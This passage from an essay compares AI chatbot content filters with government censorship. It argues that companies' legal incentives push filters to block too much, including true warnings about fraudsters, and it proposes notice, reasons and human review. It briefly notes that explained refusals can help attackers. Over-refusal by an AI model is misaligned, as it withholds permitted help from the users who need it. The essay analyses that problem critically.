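The constitutional rule binds the government, and a company that filters its own chatbot is roughly like an editor who cuts a paragraph. The company can't jail anyone, so the worry about having to obey an unlawful order doesn't apply. Users who get no answer can look elsewhere or write the text themselves. These differences would matter less if a few companies answered most people's questions and all used similar filters, and they would largely disappear if a government required the filter.

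Assessing a text before anyone has read it is as hard for companies as it is for judges. A filter scores a sentence before anyone knows who will believe it. The guardrail in the driving experiment could do better only because a simulator recorded where the car went and because the guardrail could replace a bad sentence instead of withholding it.

The bias towards blocking carries over too, and may be stronger. Robby Starbuck and Wolf River Electric could sue Google over text it had displayed. A customer who asks about a real fraudster and gets a refusal may lose money without learning that the filter blocked a true warning. That customer would be hard to find and would have a weak claim, so a company that looks only at its legal costs will block too much.

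The safeguards from the film censorship case are therefore worth copying in some form. A company could tell users that a filter has blocked a reply, give a reason and offer a quick review by a person. Reasons can help attackers, as Man and colleagues found when their guardrail explained its refusals, so the explanation may have to stay vague when the reply involves weapons or payments. The case for vagueness is much weaker when a filter blocks an answer about a person's reputation or an airline's refund rules.
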